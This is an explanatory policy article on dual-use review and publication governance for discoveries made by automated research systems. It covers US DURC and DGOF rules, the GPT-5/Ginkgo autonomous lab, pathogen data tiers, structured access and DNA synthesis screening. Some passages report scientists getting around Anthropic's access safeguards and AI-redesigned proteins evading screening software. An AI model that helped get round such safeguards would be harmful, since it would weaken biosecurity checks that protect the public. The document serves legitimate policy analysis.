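# Dual-use review and publication governance for discoveries made by automated research systems

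## How dual-use review works and what automated research systems do

Dual-use review is the procedures that funders, research institutions and journals use to decide whether research that someone could use to cause harm should be carried out, and whether it should be published. Most of the rules concern the life sciences and were written for research in which a scientist writes a plan, a committee reads it, the scientist spends months or years at the bench, and a journal reviews the resulting paper.

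AI software can now take over large parts of that sequence. It can propose experiments, pass them to laboratory robots, read the measurements and propose more. In one well-documented case, it did this at a rate of more than a hundred experiments a day. Such systems may make dangerous discoveries, possibly including some that nobody was looking for. People disagree about whether existing procedures can cope with this, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the procedures work and how much the automated systems do.

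### Dual use, DURC and information hazards

Knowledge, materials and tools are dual-use when they can serve both good and harmful ends. Gene synthesis, which means making DNA to order, is a clear example. Laboratories depend on it for drug development, but in 2002 researchers used chemical synthesis to make poliovirus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) that this event pushed private firms to begin guarding against misuse.

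Much of biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so regulators needed a narrower category. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is research done for legitimate purposes whose results could be misused, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. One example is a study that makes an animal virus spread more easily between mammals to learn which wild strains to monitor. The long dispute over H5N1 bird flu concerned work of this kind. The last official US definition dates from 2024, and the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reproduces it. It covers life-science research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products open to such misuse. That phrase matters for automated research because it requires someone to be in a position to predict what the research could yield and how it could be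 misused.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Suppose a locksmith finds that a common door lock opens with a bent hairpin and posts the trick online. The post is accurate, but it makes many doors less safe. DURC is a label for a piece of research, while knowledge from any source can pose an information hazard, including the results of a computer run that nobody would have thought to call an experiment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), now in force, lists an information hazard among the serious consequences that can bring research under the rules, but does not define the term.

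### Where review can stop a finding

Someone can stop a dangerous finding or its use at roughly five points, and different people decide at each.

At the **proposal** stage, anyone who applies for federal life-science money in the United States must first judge whether the planned work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). The policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for DGOF, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The scientist attests to the judgement in writing, the institution certifies it, and the funding agency checks it. In doubtful cases, a single federal review body makes a recommendation and the agency then decides. The prohibition does not cover most in silico research, meaning research done wholly by computer.

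During the **conduct** of the work, the decision falls mainly to the researchers. They must watch for results that would move the project into a doubtful or forbidden class, and stop and report if they find any. An institutional committee reviews approved higher-risk projects again at least once a year. Between those reviews, outsiders are unlikely to know what the work has found unless the laboratory tells them.

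The authors decide what to include in the **manuscript** and where to submit it. A grant may set conditions, such as requiring them to warn a journal before submitting.

At **publication**, the editor decides and may seek advice. The U.S. Government only makes suggestions at this stage, saying that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual for papers on potential DGOF. Researchers can also release their work outside journals. Participants at an April 2025 National Academies workshop discussed preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) and other outlets alongside journals, and many stressed that release is instantly global and permanent.

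The **purchase of materials** is a checkpoint outside research review itself. To act on a biological finding, a person usually needs physical materials, often synthetic DNA, and the firms that make DNA can refuse an order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes, from a supplier's side, how a firm compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If the firm finds a concerning match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Unlike the other four checkpoints, this one can catch a reader of the paper as well as its author.

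DNA synthesis screening is also the checkpoint that has changed most recently. Gammack calls the present arrangement largely an honor system. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals.

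The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Most other oversight depends on conditions attached to federal funding or on the voluntary cooperation of editors and firms. Institutions that take no federal funding are strongly encouraged to set up equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for funding. Such an institution could still plan and carry out a project without any outsider reading the plan.

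Even where the rules apply, the people responsible for applying them have found it hard. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers went through that year's US policy. They supported its aims but complained of undefined terms and missing guidance, and worried that two institutions would read the same rules and reach different answers. One remarked that those in charge "literally don't know how to apply this". Attendance was by invitation, so the workshop cannot show how common these problems were nationally, but the participants were the sort of people who do the reviewing. Their comments concerned research done at human speed.

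### The US rules from 2004 to 2026

The American rules go back to 2004, when the National Academies report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and recommended ways to review them. According to Gillum and colleagues, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory panel, then helped to formalise the label "dual use research of concern" (DURC). A 2012 policy set out federal oversight of DURC, a companion policy in 2014 gave duties to research institutions, and guidance in 2017 extended oversight to work that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy covering both DURC and these pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump rescinded it the day before through Executive Order 14292, which also called for a replacement. The replacement is dated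 20 July 2026, and the administration made it public on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

DGOF has therefore replaced DURC as the operative category in the United States. The older term is still used elsewhere, and the National Academies refer to DURC policies in other countries. US agencies have 180 days from the policy's date, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance, and institutions have the same period to set up their review committees. The executive order's suspension of federally funded potential DGOF research continues until the new guidance and review mechanisms are in place.

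### The research loop

An automated research system is AI software, sometimes connected to laboratory robots, that proposes, runs and interprets research with little human direction between steps. The software proposes a batch of experiments, and robots carry them out, or a computer does if the work is computational. The software then analyzes the results, revises its estimate of what works, and proposes the next batch.

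King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces automated research systems to Adam, a machine that he and his colleagues described in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. A later machine, Eve, used a similar loop to screen compounds for drugs. Both worked in narrow domains that their builders had defined in advance. Newer systems build the loop around a general-purpose language model that has broad knowledge of the literature and can write out its reasoning in English.

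The best-documented example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a robotic laboratory in Boston. They announced it on 5 February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. A preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives the details. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells. The experimenter takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a mixture of DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best recipe is hard to guess. People set the goal, which was to minimize the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent test protein.

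In each round, GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, wrote recipes to test in plastic plates with 384 small wells. A software check rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. Ginkgo's machines dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates, usually for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed to determine the amount of protein. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote its interpretation and new hypotheses in laboratory notebook entries, and designed the next plates. The companies ran six rounds in six months. The best recipe produced the protein at a cost of $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 in the best earlier published work, and its yield was 27 percent higher.

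OpenAI reports more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds. Smith and colleagues give 36,000 as the total for the project, but count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the six rounds that GPT-5 designed. The $422 figure comes from a follow-up test that staff ran by hand in small tubes, and it is compared with another group's reported cost rather than a result from a side-by-side trial. When the team tried one of the good recipes on twelve other proteins, six came out in amounts visible on a standard gel. Ginkgo Bioworks said at the time of the announcement that the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed.

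It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the model. By the fourth round, when performance jumped, the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, fuller experimental records and the rival group's paper. Ginkgo's scientists had also improved the cell extract and the DNA template. Smith and colleagues credit the jump to all these changes together, and the study's design gives no way to separate their effects.

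### What people still do

People did more in the Ginkgo project than set the goal. Ginkgo staff wrote all the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the reagents. When early results were too noisy, they tested stock solutions by hand and changed several. When GPT-5 proposed ingredients that were not on its list, people decided which to buy. Most of the enzymes it proposed were never used because no supplier sold them. Within those limits, the model chose the mixtures and interpreted the results.

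King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene in the scientific process. At level 0, the AI is an ordinary calculating tool. At level 3, people fix the question and the set of allowed actions, and the AI selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model. At level 4, it formulates subsidiary questions and runs a research programme within a broad domain, while people set the high-level goals, ethical limits and review points. At level 5, it finds important problems for itself. The Ginkgo work fits level 3 fairly well, with people widening the set of allowed ingredients during the work.

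King's August 2026 survey gives a fair picture of the field in late 2026. He thinks each part of science can be automated separately, but joining the parts remains hard. Software-only systems already go from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript, though he finds their insights largely incremental. Robotic systems choose and run physical experiments without a person in between. But he thinks no system yet matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People usually choose the domain and largely decide the instruments, materials and permitted actions in advance. King's account of these limits is more persuasive than a sceptic's would be because he has spent his career building these machines and is optimistic about them.

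The Congressional Research Service describes laboratories that can run experiments with little or no active human participation, and notes that some researchers think such tools could generate ideas and experiments beyond what they were explicitly told to do. It also reports that others think AI's current abilities in biology are overstated. A biological design on a computer remains a prediction until someone makes and tests it.

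The level of autonomy may matter less for dual-use review than it first appears. King separates autonomy from both capability and risk, and points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial work. By the same reasoning, a level 3 system could make a dangerous discovery if its search space contained one.

### Volume, and results outside any plan

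Two features of these systems strain review, and the more obvious is volume. The last three rounds of the Ginkgo work covered about 15,000 mixtures in two months, or roughly 250 a day, while the new federal review body has a target of 90 days for a single proposal. One proposal would cover all 15,000 mixtures, and nobody needs to review each well of a plate. Volume matters more for results-stage review, which means judging the risk of a finding once it exists and before anyone shares it, because somebody then has to read what the system produced. Smith and colleagues report that GPT-5 suggested so many ingredients in its many notebook entries that they asked it to analyse and rank the suggestions. That was sensible for work on a fluorescent protein, but a reviewer who did the same when looking for hazards would be relying on the system under review to point them out.

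Results that no plan contained also strain proposal-stage review, in which reviewers judge the risk of research from its plan. This review works only as far as the plan predicts the findings. The plan for a loop of this kind may consist of a goal and a list of permitted ingredients, and the system fills in the rest as it goes. In a small, harmless example from the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 tried nicotinamide, which was not among the additions it had put forward as priorities, and the compound ended up in every top recipe. An unsought hazardous result, a dangerous finding that no person involved set out to make, could arise the same way. The old DURC definition depends on what someone could reasonably have anticipated, and in such a case nobody may have anticipated anything.

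People who take these strains seriously disagree about the remedy and hold four main positions. Some would extend the existing system, so that the committees, funders and editors who judge human research judge automated research too. Others would put less effort into policing findings and more into controlling the data, tools and materials needed to act on them. Advocates of openness want early disclosure, because defenders cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about and other groups may soon discover what one group withholds. A fourth group would limit the research systems themselves and require a person's approval before the software takes certain steps.

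## The case for extending existing review to automated research

People who want existing committees, funders and editors to oversee automated research argue that a finding is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine made it. Either way, somebody has to weigh the possible harm against the benefit and answer for the choice. King notes that nobody can dismiss an AI system, take away its licence or make it compensate the people it harms, so responsibility has to stay with people and institutions. Review committees already make judgements of this kind and have the authority to enforce them. On this view, the committees need new procedures and better records, and replacing them would lose decades of experience.

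### The WHO framework and the 2026 papers

The main international text for this position is the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), published by the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO treats biosafety (preventing accidental exposure and release), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and the oversight of dual-use research as parts of one job. It calls for safeguards at every stage of a project, from the first idea through funding and laboratory work to publication and use. It also names unanticipated findings as a separate source of risk, citing a project to control mice as pests in which researchers accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent.

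Results-stage review therefore already has a place in WHO's scheme, although WHO designed the scheme around human researchers. *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) adds that institutions should adapt their safeguards when unexpected findings appear, and refers them to WHO's guidance on setting up dual-use review boards. None of this is binding, and WHO sets no specific standards because it expects each country to adapt the framework to its circumstances.

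Several 2026 papers extend this reasoning to automated research. King wants logging, auditing and institutional dual-use review to be among several layers of safeguards, because any one of them can fail. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, suggest that funders and institutions could require safety evaluations before anyone deploys an AI agent with access to biological design, chemistry or automated experiments. The agents would also keep audit logs comparable to those in biosafety frameworks. They respond to the complaint that rules hold science back by arguing that traffic codes and driver licensing helped make cars usable at scale.

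*Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats dual-use risk as a failure of auditability, with harm becoming possible where nobody can independently check what a system claims. That seems too strong. A system that records every step can still find something dangerous, and a reviewer can't decide whether to publish the finding from even a perfect record of how the system reached it.

The best practical argument for extending existing review is that automated research can leave fuller records. Much of what happens in an ordinary laboratory survives only in notebooks and memories, while an automated loop can store every design, command and measurement. A reviewer could therefore know more about a machine's result than about a person's. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), reports that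 commercial products already log agents' prompts, decisions and use of tools, and identifies the open question as what a scientifically adequate record must contain. King gives one requirement, which is that sensor readings confirm what the robot did, because a log entry alone is weaker evidence that it dispensed a liquid.

### How results-stage review would work

These papers mostly name components rather than lay out a procedure, but the components fit together. Suppose an automated system is working on pest control, as the mousepox researchers were, and one batch of results suggests that a virus has become more dangerous.

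Review would begin with a trigger, a condition that the institution writes before the work starts and software checks against every result. Here the trigger might be a death rate among infected animals above a stated level. The check should run on the raw data. King warns that an outlier may be an error or the first sign of something new, and software that removed outliers could delete the evidence before anyone saw it.

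At present, review starts when a researcher notices something and reports it, but WHO says many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work. Automatic triggers based on results are still only a proposal, and someone would have to anticipate a hazard to set a threshold for it. A broader condition, such as any large unexpected change in how a pathogen behaves, would catch more unanticipated hazards but also raise more false alarms.

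Once a result triggers review, the institution puts a hold on its release. The result stays with a small group of people, and the system stops building on it. A single laboratory can do this now if it has decided who has the authority. King proposes a "responsibility map", drawn up before deployment, that names who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system and who reports incidents. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want to connect laboratories so that agents can work across them. This would make a hold harder, because it would have to reach every site that had already received the data. A hold would also need a deadline, because otherwise a busy committee could suppress a result by never reviewing it.

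Automated triage would then sort the held results into probable instrument faults, findings already in the literature, and cases that need expert attention. Jimenez and colleagues report that publishers are already trying out AI support for reviewers. They see room for automated checks of code, data, statistics and citations, but call the trustworthiness of such tools an open question. These checks test whether a result is sound, not whether it is dangerous. The nearest working example of software that tests for danger is the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders.

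Reviewers would also have difficulty judging whether a result is sound. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an autonomous materials laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds. Later analysis showed that many were versions of known materials, and a published correction scaled back the claims of novelty. An alarming biological result could be wrong in the same way. Other laboratories can check a claim about a new material by repeating the experiment, but repeating a dangerous biological experiment is itself dangerous, and the rules on proposals may forbid it. Reviewers would therefore often have to decide about a finding that nobody had confirmed.

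An expert panel would make that decision. Many institutions already have biosafety or dual-use committees, but a French proposal comes closer to what automated research needs. Letourneur, Binder and Dupont describe a committee, put forward by France's National Council for Biological Security, in which fellow scientists follow a project throughout its life, weigh its benefits and risks case by case, and suggest safer alternatives where they can. Letourneur and colleagues prefer this to a list of forbidden topics, because no list can cover unpredictable risks.

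In the French design, Letourneur and her co-authors rely on researchers to bring cases forward, partly because researchers in constant contact with their work can notice a risk as it emerges. An automated loop may have no such person, so the trigger has to detect the risk. Letourneur and her co-authors also see journal peer review's success as an encouraging model, but Jimenez and colleagues think human referees cannot review machine-written manuscripts at scale. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar worry about ethics boards and animal-care committees, which may face many more proposals. A panel that can handle a few cases a month could fail if triage sent it hundreds.

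The panel's main choices would be to publish the result in full, redact part of it, restrict it to vetted readers, or warn the people who can defend against the danger. In the pest-control case, it might withhold the method while telling public-health agencies and vaccine developers what had happened. Editors can already ask for cuts or refuse a paper, but they have little guidance, since WHO finds no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research and says journals' voluntary checks are inconsistent. The European Commission's principle that science should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" leaves the hard judgment of when restriction is necessary to whoever applies it.

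Restricted release requires a channel for sharing the restricted details. According to the organisers' account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants in a June 2025 roundtable suggested that tests of AI's biological capabilities be reported through public findings, for accountability, and protected channels, for sensitive details. The same arrangement could work for hazardous discoveries, but someone would have to decide who gets access to the protected channel and keep that list current. The panel would also have to weigh the benefits lost by withholding knowledge. Letourneur and colleagues point out that anthrax research from the 1990s proved useful during the anthrax attacks of 2001.

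Finally, the researchers could appeal to people who had not sat on the panel. Authors can often appeal against a journal's rejection, but appeals against a security hold on a result are still mostly hypothetical. They may matter a good deal for compliance, because a team that expects to lose credit for a discovery and cannot appeal has a reason not to report it. Letourneur and colleagues similarly worry that scientists will avoid a committee if they fear sharing information with competitors who sit on it.

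### Asilomar as a precedent

Supporters of adaptation can cite recombinant DNA research as a precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, and that some experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, which gave local biosafety committees a role, and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great. Jimenez and colleagues list recombinant DNA first among the technologies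 that led science to renegotiate its institutions.

Conditions in 1975 helped a great deal. The technique was new, few laboratories could use it, and the leading scientists knew one another, so a defector would have been easy to spot and would have lost standing. Many also depended on the same public funders. WHO now estimates that there are millions of life scientists and says that only a small percentage are aware of biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use issues and able to manage them.

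Private companies are also taking up automated research. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round to look for new materials. They also describe cloud laboratories, where robots run experiments for remote customers, who can be in another country. A pause among people who know one another would not cover all of these users.

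The Asilomar precedent also applies to planning experiments rather than handling their results. Berg and his colleagues could describe the worrying experiments in advance, and the conference dealt mainly with how to do them safely. It set aside biological weapons and did not have to decide what to do with a dangerous result that already existed. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can build review around a new technology within a couple of years, but much weaker evidence that they could hold back a finding once a machine had produced it.

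### Countries and laboratories outside the rules

Critics of this position say that most of the world has no such system to extend. According to a 2026 study posted on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, fewer than 25 countries have a formal framework for dual-use research. Any such count depends on what qualifies as a framework, since some countries regulate laboratory safety but have no national oversight of biosecurity or dual-use research. WHO also says that many countries lack structures for governing biological risks, and that oversight is rarer still in fields adjacent to the life sciences and in technology hubs that are not traditional laboratories. Many automated research companies would fit that last description.

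The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not fill the gap. It has no mechanism for verifying compliance, and a legitimate research group that discovers a hazardous result by accident has not developed a weapon.

Privately funded research is a second gap in oversight, even in countries with detailed rules. In the United States, for example, most oversight comes with federal funding. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that much of the relevant innovation happens outside government, while responsibility for it is split between agencies, jurisdictions and firms. WHO urges companies to follow good practice and work closely with regulators, but this advice is not binding.

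Supporters reply that a duty can be imposed on a laboratory through the organisations it depends on. Foundations and investors could make results-stage review a condition of funding, as public funders do with review of proposals. The US purchasing rules for synthetic DNA similarly give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, and a supplier that builds a screening system for federally funded customers can use it for all its other customers.

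Cloud laboratories could take on a similar duty. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite proposals for them to check who their customers are and to form a security consortium modelled on the one gene-synthesis firms created. Screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment is largely voluntary today, and the roadmap sets such screening as a goal for the year after July 2026. Jimenez and colleagues propose that cloud laboratories require logged human authorisation for any physical experiment that an AI system starts.

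The role of insurers is the most speculative part of the reply. A private laboratory usually wants liability cover, and an insurer could require a review panel and a reporting duty as conditions of the policy. But the cover would be hard to price, because disasters that follow from a published finding would be very rare and enormous, and it might be impossible to trace one to the laboratory that made the discovery. An insurer might exclude such losses from the policy, and would then have no reason to care how the laboratory handled its findings.

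Funders and investors can at least ask to see what a project has found, but suppliers usually see only an order. They can refuse to make a piece of DNA or run an experiment even when they don't know about the discovery behind the request. They have no say over a result that a company reaches by computer and posts online, but they can control whether someone who has read it can get the materials to use it.

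## The case for controlling data, tools and materials instead of findings

Anyone can easily copy a published finding, and nobody can recall the copies, so a review panel that misses a dangerous result cannot undo the mistake. Even a panel that misses nothing cannot stop another laboratory from reaching the same result. Some biosecurity specialists would therefore put most of the effort into controlling the data, tools and materials that people need to make or use a dangerous discovery. A firm that sells DNA, for example, can keep refusing orders from customers who have already read the finding.

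Automation strengthens this argument. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, predicts that the cost of generating hypotheses will fall towards zero while physical tests stay slow and expensive. The paper is about allocating laboratories and money, but its reasoning also applies to security, because controls work best on whatever stays scarce. Controls on materials also have an advantage when a result is unplanned, because they can work even if no reviewer notices the danger.

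Limits on data, research software and computing power affect who can make a dangerous discovery. Screening of DNA orders affects who can use one.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

AI models for biology are trained on large collections of measurements, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that they will continue to need such data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Data is therefore a plausible place to apply controls.

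"Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy article published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed restricting a narrow category of pathogen data. A companion paper with the same lead authors, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
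|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below. This is the vast majority of biological data and would stay unrestricted. |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus |
| 2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect |
| 3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread and how ill they make people |
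| 4 | Changes that make viruses from families with human pandemic potential worse than known natural strains |

More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar. The five levels are Bloomfield and colleagues' suggestion for implementing them.

Controls would tighten as the level rises. Data providers could cap how much a user downloads, keep tamper-proof records of access and look for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. The most sensitive data would stay inside a "trusted research environment", where researchers' code runs on isolated computers and only outputs that pass a risk check can leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay there too, because its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, may retain information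 from that data. English health researchers already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such services have not handled large AI training runs.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. These results come from computer tests and do not show that either model could design a working pathogen. However, they indicate that leaving data out of training gives little protection once other people have both the model and the data, which is a good argument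 for restricting the data at their source.

The levels depend on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a model needs measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous things. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from such data. Sorting data by capability also requires someone to predict what a future model will learn from them, a difficulty that came up when Bloomfield discussed the plan with Lawfare.

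Scientists most need to share data quickly when a virus is spreading, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to make that decision within days.

Automated laboratories can also generate their own data. The Ginkgo project tested tens of thousands of mixtures over six rounds of experiments, and a similar system working on viruses would not need access to a repository's data. The framework is meant for newly created data, so it could limit what such a laboratory shared, but the laboratory itself would already have the data.

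### Structured access to research systems

Structured access means letting vetted users work with a tool, model or dataset under certain conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. For an AI research system, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, checks users' identities, blocks certain requests, keeps records and can close accounts. These controls work before any finding exists and apply to privately funded users as well as publicly funded ones. In January 2026 Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed such a scheme for biological AI tools in a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. As *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises it, riskier tools would have stricter access controls.

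The method works only while the developer keeps control of the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, and a skilled user can often remove its safeguards. Many biological tools have no safeguards at all. *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a press release from Australian campaigners carried by EIN Presswire, cites a survey of 375 such tools that found safeguards on only 3 percent.

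On 10 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a threat assessment that gave an unusual view of structured access in practice. The assessment described five cases, found between December and August, in which people had used the company's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of the cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic disrupted the activity in all five.

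The people involved were "working scientists" who had got around Anthropic's safeguards, including those meant to block users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service points out that Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. Anthropic said intent was hard to establish, especially when sophisticated users can hide their motives. It concluded that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, but it did not take the cases as a sign that Claude had brought biological attacks close.

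In these cases a company, Anthropic, did the work of a dual-use committee. It looked at what scientists were doing, judged the risk and stopped helping them, although no legislature or funder had given it that role. A committee would normally have the project plan and could question the researchers, but Anthropic had to rely largely on what the users typed and what it knew about their accounts. Some of the work may have been legal, or even officially approved, where the scientists were based.

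However, no American committee would have seen these projects. Catching them is an advantage over extending existing review, but its size is hard to judge because Anthropic chose and described the cases itself. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar projects it missed or how much harmless research it has interrupted.

Anthropic's proposed remedy is to rely more on account and institutional information to verify users, and to retain data to identify misuse. Verifying users this way would probably favour scientists at well-known universities over equally honest ones at small firms or in countries the company distrusts. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed that developers of the most advanced models test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. The agency could supervise a company's safeguards, but someone would still have to decide who may rule on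 a particular scientist's research and whether the scientist can appeal.

### Computing power as a control point

Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which a few firms make and which mostly sit in large data centres. Chips are easier to count than ideas, and a company that rents them out can identify its customers and cut them off. A government could therefore require a safety check before anyone uses more than a set amount of computing power.

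The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because these models can be worrying at a much smaller size. But a lower threshold also catches many more harmless projects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

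The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to the danger. Training an existing model further, as Bloomfield's co-authors did with Evo 2, usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train it originally, and running a finished model may take even less. Bloomfield and colleagues favour data controls partly because computing resources are already widely accessible.

Computing power may be more useful as a place to apply other checks. *Agentic Economies* proposes public computing clusters for basic research, with software that allocates quotas at machine speed and refers a request to a person when the request is large or its assessment is uncertain. The purpose is fair allocation, but an operator could add questions about hazards to the same process. These checks would cover only people who needed the cluster, so a company with its own chips would never have to apply.

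### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since the 2000s, but Gammack explains from inside the industry why this has not been enough. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a firm that skips it may win customers, and one careless supplier can undermine the other suppliers' screening.

The White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, of November 2026, is an attempt to change this. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. Certification is voluntary, but suppliers without it can't sell these products to those grantees.

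According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a certified supplier must do the following:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) or more, using a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify the customer;
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

The 50-nucleotide length was already planned in the 2024 framework. Suppliers were to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides at first, as the Center for Health Security explains, and in stretches of 50 from October 2026. The policy also requires new benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

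A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their staff buy.

Much of the detail is left to NIST, which must write the standards for screening and customer checks, maintain the list and algorithm that define a "sequence of concern", verify the screening systems, and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These duties are subject to available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in *Science*, reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

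AI developers have few duties under the policy. The Congressional Research Service reads it as placing duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of biological design tools or the AI models behind them. A developer whose system designs a dangerous sequence would apparently not have to check the design or warn anyone about it. The July policy on dangerous research does not fill this gap, because its prohibition mostly excludes purely computational work.

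Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 see further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about pieces of DNA below the length limit and customers who split purchases across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not require anyone to replace the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

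For automated research, the hardest problem is recognising the danger. Most screening software compares an order with known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look different but keep a harmful function. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that the tests were run entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study was published.

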